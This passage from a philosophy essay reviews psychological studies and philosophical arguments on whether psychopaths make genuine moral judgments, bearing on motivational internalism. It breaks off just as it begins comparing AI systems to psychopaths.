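Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, suspected that Cima had mixed two kinds of psychopath. Some psychopaths have little anxiety and perhaps an inborn lack of emotion. Others are very anxious, and their psychopathic behavior may result from too much emotion. Koenigs and colleagues tested 24 psychopathic inmates of a Wisconsin prison, who all scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, and 24 inmates who scored 20 or less. They too asked "Would you…?", and these are the average shares of "yes" answers:

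| Group | Impersonal harms | Personal harms | Killing one to save several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other inmates (24) | 59% | 46% | 61% |
| High-anxious psychopaths (12) | 79% | 49% | 63% |
| Low-anxious psychopaths (12) | 73% | 58% | 74% |

The low-anxious psychopaths accepted more personal harms than the non-psychopathic inmates, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the high-anxious psychopaths did not. But to show that anxiety matters, Koenigs and colleagues needed a difference between the two groups of psychopaths, and they found no significant one with their usual test. They did find a difference when they compared the least anxious third of the psychopaths with the most anxious third. However, each of these groups had eight men who gave ten answers each, and the researchers counted every answer as if it came from a different man. One man's answers tend to be alike, so this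 makes the difference look more reliable than it is.

Both kinds of psychopath clearly accepted more of the impersonal harms, though a lack of emotional aversion should matter most for personal ones. The impersonal scenarios included lying on one's taxes to save money. A man who says he would do that is describing his conduct, and he may well think it is wrong.

*Would you?* (Rijnders, van den Hoogen and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 male psychopathic patients from maximum-security forensic hospitals in the Netherlands. None was taking antipsychotics or common antidepressants, and all had the maximum score for callousness and lack of empathy on the PCL-R. The patients made no more utilitarian choices than 26 security guards and nursing staff, contrary to what we would expect if coldness made people utilitarian. A nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone associated with empathy, had no detectable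 effect on the patients' choices.

Rijnders and colleagues suggest that Koenigs may have got a different result by using a PCL-R cut-off of 30 instead of their 26. The different cut-offs can't explain much, because their patients averaged 31.1, about the same as the psychopaths in Wisconsin. Patients with higher PCL-R scores were less willing to harm someone who would otherwise have been safe (r = −0.54). Rijnders and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they say this may be a chance finding.

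Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found something similar in 60 male offenders from German prisons and forensic hospitals. (This is Nicole Hauser, not Cima's co-author Marc Hauser.) Total PCL-R scores were unrelated to the men's answers, but scores on some groups of items were related to them. Men who scored higher on the four affective items, such as lack of remorse, judged sacrifices less acceptable (β = −0.48, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 is normally the strongest possible). Men who scored higher on the interpersonal items, such as charm and manipulativeness, were more willing to make them (β = 0.29).

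These figures come from a model that adjusts each group of items for the others and for age and IQ. Without the adjustment, the correlations between the affective items and the men's judgments were only −0.20 to −0.28. Offenders who are emotionally cold also tend to be manipulative, and the effects of the two are hard to separate with only 60 men. But nothing in these results suggests that emotional coldness makes offenders more utilitarian.

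Even if psychopaths did make more utilitarian choices, this would not show that their moral judgment is defective. Many philosophers would pull the switch, and some would push the man. Gawronski and Ng (2024) add in *Beyond Trolleyology* that a utilitarian answer is ambiguous. People may push the man because they care a lot about the five, because they care little about the rule against killing, or just because they prefer doing something to doing nothing.

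They separate these possibilities with what they call the CNI model, for consequences, norms and inaction. In one of their dilemmas, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a medication that will kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it causes only stomach cramps. In two further versions, the director must decide whether to break the student's quarantine to save her life. Someone sensitive to consequences changes his answer depending on whether the virus is deadly. Someone sensitive to norms refuses to kill the student but agrees to rescue her, and someone who prefers inaction says no every time.

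*Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* applies this model to non-offenders in China. Among 869 people, those with more psychopathic traits made slightly more utilitarian judgments (r = 0.12, so the traits account for 1% to 2% of the variation). They were also less sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences.

### Judging an act and choosing it

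Someone can think an act is acceptable and still be unwilling to do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) therefore asked participants whether the act in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are heading for 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is sleeping.

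The participants were 102 French university students, 91 of them women, who filled in a questionnaire about their own psychopathic traits. Students with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits were more likely to say they *would* sacrifice someone. For each 10 extra points on these traits, nearly two standard deviations, the odds of saying yes were about 50% higher. The same traits did not significantly predict what the students judged acceptable. Answers to the two questions differed most clearly when the potential victim was a relative, such as a cousin. Having a relative as the victim cut the odds of students saying they would make the sacrifice by about two-thirds but had no detectable effect on whether they thought it acceptable.

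Tassy and colleagues think earlier studies may have disagreed because they asked different questions. According to them, Cima asked psychopaths whether an act was moral and found nothing unusual, while Koenigs asked what they would do and found a difference. But Cima reports asking "Would you X?", and Koenigs says he followed Cima's format, so the two studies asked the same kind of question and still got different results.

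Hauser and colleagues asked offenders both questions, and their results give little support to the idea that psychopaths judge normally but choose differently. The interpersonal items predicted choices significantly (β = 0.29) and judgments not quite significantly (β = 0.25). They infer from this difference in significance that manipulative offenders will do what they don't consider acceptable, but the two effects are almost the same size. Offenders who found a sacrifice more acceptable were also more willing to make it, with a correlation of 0.89 in the standard version of the task.

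Even if Tassy's result did hold for psychopaths, a gap between judging and choosing would fit both externalism and Hare's view. An externalist could say that psychopaths judge as other people do but are less moved by their judgments. A defender of Hare could say that when psychopaths call a sacrifice unacceptable, they are only using the word in inverted commas, which would explain why their answers look normal.

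A more useful test would compare what people themselves find acceptable with what they believe society finds acceptable. Gawronski and Ng describe a study that did this with online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People with many psychopathic traits might give unusual answers because they are wrong about society's standards, or because they know those standards and don't share them. Gawronski and Ng report that both factors contribute.

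People who knowingly depart from society's standards aren't just reporting those standards, which counts against the inverted-commas reading. But they aren't amoralists if they don't judge the act wrong. The participants were also ordinary online workers, and probably few of them were psychopaths.

### Accidents, fear and moral foundations

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders on stories in which people harm others on purpose, try to harm them but fail, harm them by accident, or do nothing harmful. The two groups differed only on accidental harms, which the psychopaths judged more permissible. Suppose a woman puts poison in a friend's coffee, reasonably believing it is sugar. Most people blame her a little, and psychopaths apparently blame her less.

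Young and colleagues think that the psychopaths failed to appreciate what the victim went through. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that they judged badly. Many philosophers would say that the woman did nothing wrong if she had no way of knowing about the poison, and that other people let sympathy for the victim distort their judgment. The psychopaths also judged deliberate and attempted harms much as the other offenders did, so they could take account of what someone intended.

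Elise Cardinale and Abigail Marsh tested moral judgments more closely related to what psychopaths are supposed to lack. In three studies published in 2015, they found that people with more psychopathic traits were more accepting of causing others fear, but judged physical harm much as other people did. This fits other evidence that psychopaths are bad at recognizing fear. However, the participants came from the general community.

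In 2011, Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues asked prisoners how much various considerations, or "moral foundations", matter in deciding what is right and wrong. The more psychopathic prisoners gave less weight to preventing harm and to fairness. In this questionnaire, unlike in the dilemmas, people state directly what they think is morally relevant. If the prisoners answered honestly, some psychopaths differ from other people in their moral opinions, not only in how much they care about them. But someone who gives harm less weight still has an opinion about right and wrong, just as someone with unusual political priorities still has political opinions.

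### How much a few small studies can support

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld conducted a meta-analysis of many such studies and, according to Hauser and colleagues, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Even this relationship may not hold for psychopaths. Rijnders and colleagues point out that the link between psychopathic traits and utilitarian choices is well supported only in community samples, and that studies of diagnosed psychopaths have conflicting results. A student who scores fairly high on a self-report personality questionnaire is very different from a man who scores 32 on the PCL-R, so psychologists can't assume that a slight tendency in the student will be a strong one in the man.

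Jalava and Griffiths, Larsen, and Sackris have warned philosophers against drawing large conclusions from a few small studies of psychopaths. Blair's study of the moral/conventional task included 10 psychopaths, Cima's included 14, Young's 20, Rijnders's 21 and Koenigs's 24. Together, the five studies included at most 89 psychopathic men and used three different tasks. Philosophers can cite Blair alone to claim that psychopaths don't understand morality, or Cima alone to claim that they understand it but don't care.

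Cima and colleagues also report figures that can't all be right. They classified men as psychopaths if they scored at least 26 on the PCL-R, and they report a mean score of 27.1 for the psychopaths, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The maximum score is 40, so if every psychopath scored at least 26 and the mean was 27.1, the standard deviation could not be more than about 4. Either some of the "psychopaths" scored below the cut-off or there is a mistake in the figures.

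Small samples make it easy to miss a real difference, so Cima's results can't show that psychopaths' judgments are normal. When a small study does find a significant difference, it is often a fluke or an overestimate. The safest conclusion is that psychologists have not found any large and consistent abnormality in what psychopaths say about right and wrong.

### Automatic reactions

Psychopaths may say the right things without meaning them. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators therefore gave prisoners a test that is hard to fake because it measures reactions that take less than a second. It uses priming, in which one word affects how people respond to the next.

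Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit moral evaluations*, explain how a test of this kind works. (Sinnott-Armstrong was one of them.) A participant sees a yellow word and then a blue one. He must ignore the yellow word, which is the prime, and quickly say whether the blue word names something morally wrong. If "murder" comes first and "baking" second, the correct answer is "not wrong". But if the thought of murder sets off an automatic negative reaction, he may say "wrong" by mistake. Cameron and colleagues use the pattern of mistakes to estimate three things:

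- **Intentional judgment:** how often he judges the blue word correctly, as instructed.
- **Unintentional judgment:** how often the yellow word determines his answer when intentional judgment fails.
- **Response bias:** how often he says "wrong" when neither of these determines his answer.

Suppose a man's intentional judgment works 80% of the time. When it fails, the prime determines his answer 30% of the time, and otherwise he says "wrong" half the time. He will then call baking wrong in 13% of trials after "murder" (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5), but in only 7% after a harmless prime (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5), because a harmless prime favours the right answer. If the prime determined his answer in only 10% of the failures, the figures would be 11% and 9%. A smaller gap between the two error rates therefore indicates a weaker automatic reaction to murder.

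Cameron and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic tendencies had weaker automatic reactions to words for wrongs such as murder, but not to words for things that are bad without being immoral. They developed the task with undergraduates, not diagnosed offenders. Sinnott-Armstrong reports the same pattern in prisoners. Those high in psychopathy had much weaker automatic reactions to moral wrongs than those low in psychopathy, or none, but reacted normally to other negative things. His summary gives no sample size or effect size, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

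The prisoners reacted normally to other negative words, which helps to rule out an explanation based on attention. Some psychologists think that psychopaths concentrate narrowly on the task in front of them and miss everything else, which could make them good at following the instruction to ignore the prime. But then they should have ignored the other negative words too.

An earlier study, *They know the words, but not the music* (Blair, Richell and colleagues, 2006), found a less specific problem. In priming tests, words related in meaning affected psychopaths' responses as much as other people's, but words with a shared emotional tone affected psychopaths less. So their weakness was with emotion in general. This is hard to reconcile with Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that prisoners high in psychopathy react normally to negative things that have nothing to do with morality.

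If Sinnott-Armstrong's finding is right, psychopaths lack an automatic reaction that most people have to murder. He concludes that they don't make moral judgments in the sense that other people do, and that they use moral language in inverted commas. His argument comes to roughly this:

1. Prisoners high in psychopathy have little or no automatic negative reaction to serious wrongs.
2. Someone who has no such reaction doesn't appreciate that these acts are wrong.
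3. Someone who doesn't appreciate that an act is wrong doesn't make an ordinary moral judgment about it.
4. So prisoners high in psychopathy don't make ordinary moral judgments about serious wrongs.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that a larger study could settle. The priming task doesn't support premise 2 or premise 3. The model that Cameron and colleagues use separates intentional from unintentional judgment, so a person could score zero on unintentional judgment and still correctly say that murder is wrong every time. This doesn't prove that he believes it, because someone who was only reporting common opinion would give the same answers. But researchers can't conclude that a person hasn't made a moral judgment just because he shows no reaction.

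Automatic reactions and moral judgments don't always occur together in ordinary people either. The woman who still feels guilty about shopping on Sundays reacts to it without judging it wrong. Someone persuaded by an argument against buying cheap clothes may judge it wrong long before the word "shirt" triggers any reaction, if it ever does. Sinnott-Armstrong allows for gray areas and limits his claim to acts like murder and serious assault, to which nearly everyone except psychopaths reacts. But perhaps most people react to murder because they have both judged it wrong and learned to feel horror at it, while psychopaths have only judged it wrong.

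Sinnott-Armstrong's own comparison with implicit bias supports the same conclusion. Many people sincerely believe that all races are equal but have automatic reactions that favor one of them. Psychologists usually say that the belief is real and the reaction conflicts with it, not that these people hold the belief only in inverted commas. If someone can believe in equality despite a contrary reaction, a psychopath can presumably believe that murder is wrong without having any reaction to it.

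He has a better case if he claims only that psychopaths don't *appreciate* that murder is wrong. Criminal law in many places distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from appreciating it, and he uses the priming results to give this vague distinction some content. But he describes the person who knows without appreciating as someone who knows only that an act is legally or socially prohibited. That leaves out a man who thinks murder is wrong, and not merely prohibited, but has no feeling about it. The priming task can't distinguish this man from one who knows only what is prohibited, because neither would react to the word "murder".

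## Whether psychopaths make moral judgments

An interviewer asked a man serving time for theft whether he had ever committed a violent offense. He said no, but that he "once had to kill someone". *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (Jasser 2017) takes this exchange from a book by the psychologist Robert Hare. Suppose the man also said that killing is wrong. He may believe it and not care. He may understand the word "wrong" too poorly to believe it at all. Or he may partly understand the word and believe something close to what other people believe. Philosophers have defended each of these interpretations, mostly by citing the same few studies.

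### Judging and not caring

If psychopaths believe what they say about right and wrong, there is a short argument against internalism:

1. Some psychopaths judge that certain acts are wrong.
2. They have no motivation at all to avoid those acts.
3. According to simple internalism, nobody can judge an act wrong without some motivation to avoid it.
4. So simple internalism is false.

Philosophers often associate this argument with Shaun Nichols. He does think that ordinary people are willing to credit a psychopath with moral understanding, and that internalism therefore doesn't describe the ordinary concept of moral judgment. But he also thinks psychopaths are bad at making what he calls core moral judgments. As Wonderly explains, these judgments depend on a stored body of rules against harming people and on an emotional mechanism triggered by other people's suffering. Nichols thinks this mechanism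 is defective in psychopaths, so he wouldn't say that a psychopath who calls hitting wrong is in quite the same state of mind as other people who call it wrong.

Adina Roskies defends premise 1 more directly. In a 2008 reply that Wonderly quotes, she accepts that psychopaths may reason differently about moral norms and may even have impaired moral concepts, but she thinks it plausible that these are still moral concepts. Her view is reasonable, since Burge's patient has beliefs about arthritis despite his poor grasp of it. Premise 2 is harder to defend, because psychologists have shown only that any moral motivation psychopaths have rarely stops them from doing wrong, not that they have none.

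### Too erratic to grasp the concept

Roskies was replying to Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, who argued in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"* that psychopaths don't make genuine moral judgments. According to Wonderly, they cite three difficulties: psychopaths do badly at telling moral from conventional wrongs, make exceptions of themselves when they form value judgments, and misuse moral words in conversation.

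The conversations are the most striking part of this evidence. One man described how he had kidnapped, raped and killed a woman, and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" to his interviewer as the secret of a good relationship. Another said how much he cared about his hard-working mother, and then that he still had some of the money he had stolen from her and would spend it on a party when he got out. Kennett and Fine's argument comes to roughly this:

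1. Someone who possesses a concept applies it fairly consistently and sees what follows from applying it.
2. Psychopaths don't do this with moral concepts.
3. So psychopaths don't possess moral concepts, and don't make moral judgments.

The argument doesn't depend on whether psychopaths are motivated, so externalists can't object that it assumes internalism. But premise 2 is doubtful. A man who praises compassion to an interviewer may be trying to charm her, in which case his remark is evidence of dishonesty, not confusion. Psychologists are also more likely to write down the strange things psychopaths say than the ordinary ones. And people who make exceptions of themselves usually know the rule. For example, a driver who curses others for texting at the wheel and then does it himself knows it is dangerous.

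The confusion also extends well beyond morality. Kennett and Steve Matthews, whom Jasser quotes, say that psychopaths are generally unconstrained by accuracy, intelligibility and consistency. Jasser also mentions an experiment in which criminal psychopaths made more errors than other people when classifying abstract words such as "justice". The thief who said he had never been violent but had killed someone was careless with the word "violent". Few people would conclude from this that he had no concept of violence, and it is hard to see why careless moral talk should show that he has no concept of wrongness.

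### An impaired capacity

Victor Kumar argued in 2016 that psychopaths have a partial capacity for moral judgment, and that both sides are wrong to treat the question as all or nothing. On his account, people who think an act is morally wrong think that it is seriously wrong, that it is wrong in other places too, and that nobody in charge can make it acceptable. He thinks people also regard morality as objective, so that when two people disagree about a moral question, at least one must be mistaken, but he sets this feature aside because the studies of psychopaths didn't test it. Someone could have only part of this concept of moral wrongness. For example, he might think robbery is serious, but only in the way that breaking an important rule is serious.

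If Kumar is right, psychopaths don't refute internalism, because a counterexample has to be someone who clearly makes a moral judgment and has no motivation to act on it. Psychopaths might even support internalism, since their weak moral judgment and weak moral motivation seem to go together. Jesse Prinz has said that they are useful evidence for internalism, and Denham argues that their combination of cognitive and motivational deficits supports it.

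Kumar disagrees, because he thinks internalism can't explain why psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired. This seems right. If someone says hitting is bad because it's against the rules and never mentions the victim, the claim that everyone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it doesn't explain his answer. A better explanation would be that other people's pain has little effect on him. That could have made it harder for him to learn what is wrong with hitting people, and could also explain why he doesn't mind doing it. Externalists can accept all of this, because they agree that judgment and motivation usually go together and deny only that they must.

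An internalist could reply that a moral judgment motivates people in proportion to how fully they make it. Kumar answers with the example of two people who are both fully convinced that secret government surveillance is wrong. One is an activist and the other does nothing about it, so their motivation differs greatly even though they make the judgment equally fully.

Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the emotional grammar of psychopaths*, argues that psychopaths live by a different emotional order that works well enough for them, rather than just having less of what other people have. He says they understand other minds well but respond to them with a negative form of empathy, which he calls indolent sympathy. He also says that this lets them feign morality. Someone who has his own standards and only pretends to share ours is more like an immoralist who keeps his views to himself,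 not an amoralist.

### Who decides what counts as a moral judgment

Suppose a psychopath consistently condemns robbery in interviews, then robs a pharmacy without reluctance. An internalist will say that he never really judged robbery wrong, and an externalist will say that he did but wasn't moved by the judgment. They could agree about everything he said in the interviews and still disagree, because only the internalist requires motivation for moral judgment. Each side therefore seems to have to assume its own conclusion to interpret the evidence for it.

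Kauppinen (2007), in *Essays in Philosophical Moral Psychology*, argues that a criterion for moral judgment has to come before the data. A philosopher might propose, for example, that to think lying is wrong is to accept a norm that prescribes guilt for lying. This implies that anyone who doesn't accept such a norm doesn't really think lying is wrong, whatever she says. Kauppinen says the proposal isn't a generalization from observing people who think lying is wrong. Given this criterion, psychologists know what to look for and can investigate what leads people to accept such norms.

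Prinz, whom Kauppinen quotes as an opponent, considers it "essentially an empirical question" whether ordinary moral concepts have an emotional component, because it concerns what goes on in people's heads when they use moral words. He thinks psychopaths help answer it, since they lack certain emotions and, in his view, can't make moral judgments. But to use psychopaths as evidence, he needs some way of telling that they don't make moral judgments other than their lack of those emotions. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, examines the evidence that Prinz and others rely on and finds no compelling reason to think that moral judgment requires emotion.

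Looking at more cases may not help. Kauppinen (2013) observes in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* that internalists and externalists can both tell persuasive stories about actual people as well as imaginary ones.

Still, both sides agree that nobody can judge an act wrong without having the concept of wrongness, so externalists can't cite a psychopath who lacks that concept as a counterexample to internalism. Tests of understanding can therefore disqualify psychopaths as counterexamples without assuming that internalism is true. But they can't show that psychopaths *are* counterexamples, because an internalist can always say that someone who passes them all still lacks the motivation that moral judgment requires.

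### Moral judgment as a natural kind

Kumar tries to find a criterion that favors neither side by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, like water. As in the defense of Turiel's criteria, we would start with judgments that everyone counts as moral and find out which features reliably occur together in them. Kumar then asks whether psychopaths' judgments have those features too. Kauppinen accepts that researchers could in principle discover the essence of something philosophers care about in this way, though he thinks reflection on concepts can also establish some important truths.

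However, nearly everyone whose judgments we would start with is motivated by them. Motivation accompanies moral judgment about as reliably as authority-independence does, perhaps more reliably, given how many people accept serious harms once someone in charge has approved them. So an internalist can ask why Kumar's list leaves it out. Kumar could reply that motivation is only an effect of moral judgment, as fever is an effect of flu and not part of the virus. But we know this about fever because we have a good theory of flu. To say which features of moral judgment are effects, we would need an equally good theory of moral judgment, and internalists and externalists would propose different ones. It would still be some progress for them to argue about which theory explains the evidence better.

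Even if Kumar's list is right, it may not support his conclusion that psychopaths' judgments fall short of being moral judgments. A three-legged dog lacks a typical feature of dogs but is still a dog. Similarly, a psychopath's judgment that robbery is wrong might lack a typical feature of moral judgments and still be a moral judgment. Roskies says something similar about impaired moral concepts, and if she is right, psychopaths could be counterexamples to internalism.

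Kumar's conclusion also depends on psychopaths having trouble with the moral/conventional distinction. He isn't persuaded by the forced-choice study in which offenders' total psychopathy scores made no difference, because he thinks that task is too easy. But the main evidence for his view is Blair's study of ten men. If larger studies found that psychopaths draw the distinction normally, Kumar's criterion would no longer exclude them, but it wouldn't show that they make moral judgments. He accepts that having moral concepts is necessary but not sufficient for making moral judgments.

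### What a survey of laypeople can show

In Nichols's survey, most students said that John, a fictional killer, really understands that hurting others is wrong. The students knew only what Nichols had told them about John, so their answers provide no evidence about actual psychopaths. But Björklund and colleagues note that one reason to ask people who have never studied metaethics is that philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may depend on the theories they already hold.

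If almost everyone who knows how to use moral words would say that an unmoved person judges an act wrong, that would be good evidence against internalism as a claim about the ordinary concept. Kumar points out that the opposite result would not be good evidence for internalism. Perhaps people deny that psychopaths make moral judgments only because they believe that judgment and motivation are in fact closely linked. Similarly, most people would say that a woman who hasn't drunk anything for a year must be dead, even though drinking isn't part of the meaning of "alive".

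Kumar also doubts that surveys can undermine Smith's version of internalism, because people would first have to decide whether John is practically rational, which they have no special ability to do. The phrase "really understands" is ambiguous, since a juror who says that a defendant understood that robbery is wrong may mean only that he knew society forbids it. Since the people in Björnsson's larger survey split almost evenly over the same story, ordinary usage doesn't clearly favor either side.

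### Patients with frontal damage

Unlike psychopaths, who may never have had a normal grasp of morality, people who damage their ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults usually had one before the injury. Afterwards they often behave irresponsibly and show little guilt or empathy, so some neurologists call their condition "acquired sociopathy". Roskies (2003) argued that these patients have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments but aren't inclined to act on them, and are therefore "walking counterexamples" to internalism.

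The history of patients with ventromedial frontal damage makes it easier to believe that they have moral concepts. A patient who thought lying was wrong last year, and who gives the same answers and reasons this year, seems to have kept the belief. Michael Cholbi replied that the patients don't have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that Cholbi's other commitments leave him unable to explain the patients' behavior without attributing moral beliefs to them.

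Kennett and Fine question both whether the patients have moral beliefs and whether they lack moral motivation. One reason for doubt is that the patients mostly answer questions about what people in general should do. According to Jasser, one of their symptoms is difficulty getting from abstract moral claims to practical knowledge about themselves. So a patient might agree that people ought to keep their promises without ever thinking "I ought to call my brother tonight, as I promised". If internalism is only about personal judgments like this one, he isn't a counterexample. Researchers could find out by asking him what he ought to do that evening and seeing whether he tries to do it.

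It is also unclear whether the patients have lost all moral motivation. Researchers have measured how much the patients sweat when they see disturbing pictures, but sweating little is poor evidence about what someone wants. Few of the patients are seriously violent. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who needed two hours to get ready for work and spent whole days shaving and washing his hair. EVR clearly had trouble getting things done, but that doesn't show he was indifferent to cruelty.

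In a gambling experiment that Jasser describes, players chose cards from four decks. Two decks offered large wins but even larger losses, and the other two offered smaller wins and much smaller losses. Most people began with the large-win decks and moved to the others, but patients with frontal damage stayed with the large-win decks. Damasio thinks these patients still respond to punishment but prefer an immediate reward. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* similarly appeals to patients' standing desires for greater and more immediate rewards. If such desires merely outweigh a moral motive that the patients still have, the patients are not counterexamples to simple internalism.

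Internalists who restrict their claim to practically rational people can exclude EVR without settling these questions. Roskies is among the critics who worry that such restrictions make internalism trivial, but calling EVR irrational isn't ad hoc, because he can't finish a routine task like shaving. Patients like him are therefore better evidence than psychopaths that moral beliefs can survive a change in motives, but weaker evidence that those motives are gone.

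### Autistic people and concern for reasons

Psychopaths are often skilled at working out what other people want, which helps them manipulate people. Many autistic people find it difficult to work out what others want, yet many are very conscientious, and some develop explicit rules for situations that other people handle intuitively. In a 2002 paper, Kennett used this contrast to argue that the ability to read other people's minds isn't what makes someone a moral agent. She thinks psychopaths lack a concern for reasons. In her Kantian view, the core moral motive is "reverence for reason", a concern to act as reason requires.

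Kennett also holds that to judge an act wrong is to think there is a reason against it. On this view, if a psychopath sees nothing as a reason, he makes no moral judgments. But being indifferent to reasons could also mean recognizing them and not caring. A psychopath might agree that his victim's pain is a very good reason to stop, but continue anyway. The comparison with autistic people doesn't show which kind of indifference psychopaths have.

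Kennett's argument from autism also doesn't show that moral judgment is possible without feeling. Working out that a friend is upset is different from minding. An autistic woman may miss the signs but be very distressed once told, while a psychopath may notice at once and not mind. Nichols could accept everything Kennett says about mind-reading and still hold that psychopaths lack an emotional response to suffering that autistic people have. In a 2008 reply to Kennett, Victoria McGeer suggested that autistic people's conscientiousness may itself rest on feeling, such as a strong desire for order.

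Autistic people differ greatly, so we can't infer from a few personal accounts how most of them think about morality. But Kennett's argument requires only that some people are conscientious despite finding others hard to read, and plainly many are.

### Psychopaths who neglect themselves

Hervey Cleckley's patient Chester hated confinement but kept doing the things that led to it, although people had shown him the connection many times. Jasser describes a card game in which the odds gradually got worse. Other players quit, but psychopaths kept playing until the end and lost their winnings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Psychopaths Cheat and Take Risks Due to Impaired Social Understanding* reports a study in which psychopaths reasoned poorly about both social contracts and taking precautions.

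In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues from such evidence that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, so philosophers who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' moral failings just as well as philosophers who base it on emotion can. Wonderly summarizes how the impairment might lead to these failings. Psychopaths act on impulse, overestimate their abilities and don't change course when things go badly, which makes it harder for them to pursue their ends effectively or to ask whether everyone could act as they do.

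Jasser draws a conclusion about internalism:

1. Psychopaths and patients with frontal damage disregard their own interests as well as other people's.
2. The best explanation is that they don't see norms of any kind as binding on them.
3. Someone who sees no norms as binding doesn't sincerely judge that he ought to do anything.
4. So these people don't make moral judgments without being motivated.

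She also proposes that internalism should be about what people think they ought to do all things considered, whether for moral or other reasons. Gary Watson explains psychopaths' failures similarly. He thinks they can't value anything, where valuing something includes criticizing and correcting oneself for falling short of it.

Premise 2 is the weak point. Many smokers are sure they ought to quit but smoke anyway, and Chester may likewise have thought he ought to behave differently. If we conclude from his conduct that he didn't, we are assuming that people are motivated to do what they think they ought to do, which is internalism again in a wider form. Jasser considers the objection that psychopaths might be counterexamples to this wider internalism too. She answers that their judgments about what they ought to do aren't sincere. Her evidence is partly their contradictory remarks, so her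 argument shares the weaknesses of Kennett and Fine's.

A general blindness to norms would also be unlikely to damage psychopaths' morals so much more than their prudence. Wonderly asks why their moral failings seem so much worse than their other failures of reason. Levy notes that some psychopaths plan well enough to succeed in business.

### Knowing and appreciating

Denham describes a successful media personality called Dan, who told a psychologist that he had felt nothing at his best friend's funeral. Dan knew that his friend had died young and that this was a great misfortune, but we would naturally say that he didn't appreciate the misfortune. Perhaps psychopaths know that murder is wrong in the same limited way.

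In 1977, Antony Duff argued that psychopaths lack a "participant understanding" of any value, moral or otherwise. An outsider can learn what a community counts as honorable and report it correctly. Someone with a participant understanding can also discuss the value, extend it to new cases and criticize how others apply it, because she sees its significance. Duff thinks this takes appropriate emotions and a practical commitment to the value, which means seeing it as a source of reasons for action. On his view, psychopaths are no more answerable for what they do than young children.

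Duff combines two requirements, but a person can meet one without the other. Nora, the newspaper columnist, discusses, extends and criticizes moral values every week with no commitment to them. If participant understanding includes commitment, she lacks that understanding by definition, but she may still believe that reading the diary is wrong. The comparison with children has a similar limitation. We don't hold a four-year-old fully answerable for hitting her brother, yet most children of that age think that hitting is wrong and would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. So psychopaths may judge their crimes to be wrong even if they aren't answerable for them.

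The distinction between knowing and appreciating matters in court because, in many places, a defendant isn't criminally responsible if a mental disorder left him unable to appreciate that what he did was wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that psychopaths meet this test. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure, specialized institutions that aim to manage and treat them rather than punish them.

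Lawmakers haven't always wanted the insanity test to cover psychopaths. Under the American Law Institute's 1962 Model Penal Code, an insanity defense can rest on the defendant's inability to appreciate the wrongfulness of his conduct, but an abnormality doesn't count as a mental disease if its only sign is repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Because lawmakers must also consider public safety and deterrence when deciding whom to excuse, the legal meaning of "appreciate" is a poor guide to what it takes to have a moral belief.

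Some philosophers think psychopaths are blameworthy whether or not they appreciate moral reasons. Matthew Talbert points out that a psychopath can treat the pleasure of having your watch as a reason to take it, and judge that the effect on you is no reason not to. Talbert thinks this contemptuous judgment is enough to make the psychopath blameworthy. But a psychopath who judges this way doesn't think he has a moral reason to leave your watch alone, so he is a bad example of someone who agrees that stealing is wrong and doesn't care.

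Levy thinks that psychopaths deserve much less blame, and one of his arguments doesn't depend on whether they have moral concepts. It concerns their concept of a person:

1. A person is someone who sees herself as continuing through time, with plans and projects of her own.
2. Killing or harming a person is especially bad because it interferes with those plans.
3. Many psychopaths have trouble imagining themselves in the past or the future, so they probably don't fully grasp what it is to have a life with plans and projects.
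4. So they can't intend the special kind of harm that only persons can suffer, and they deserve less blame than someone who can.

For premise 3, Levy cites a prisoner who meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of these. He also thinks some psychopaths' remarks show that they don't see their victims as having lives of their own. One said that a man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Another felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug.

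The men who made these remarks may have understood that their victims had plans, and not cared. A swindler who talks a widow out of her retirement savings has to know what she was saving for. Someone can also be bad at making plans and still know what a plan is. Levy himself allows that psychopaths vary, that the argument may apply only to those who function badly, and that one study he relies on didn't test psychopaths.

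Suppose Levy is right that some psychopaths have a poor grasp of what persons are. He compares what such a psychopath intends when he hurts someone to what the rest of us would intend if we hurt an animal that isn't a person. But most people think it is wrong to torture a dog, and they can think so without believing that the dog has long-term plans. The psychopath could similarly judge that it is wrong to hurt people because it causes them pain. He would be missing part of what makes murder so bad, perhaps a large part, but he could still believe that murder is wrong.

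## AI systems compared with psychopaths and amoralists

A chatbot can explain why robbery is wrong at least as clearly as Nora could in her column, but many people doubt that it cares. Journalists have expressed this doubt in headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths". Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, asks which properties AI systems and psychopaths share, and what follows for moral and criminal responsibility.

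### Two kinds of amoral calculator

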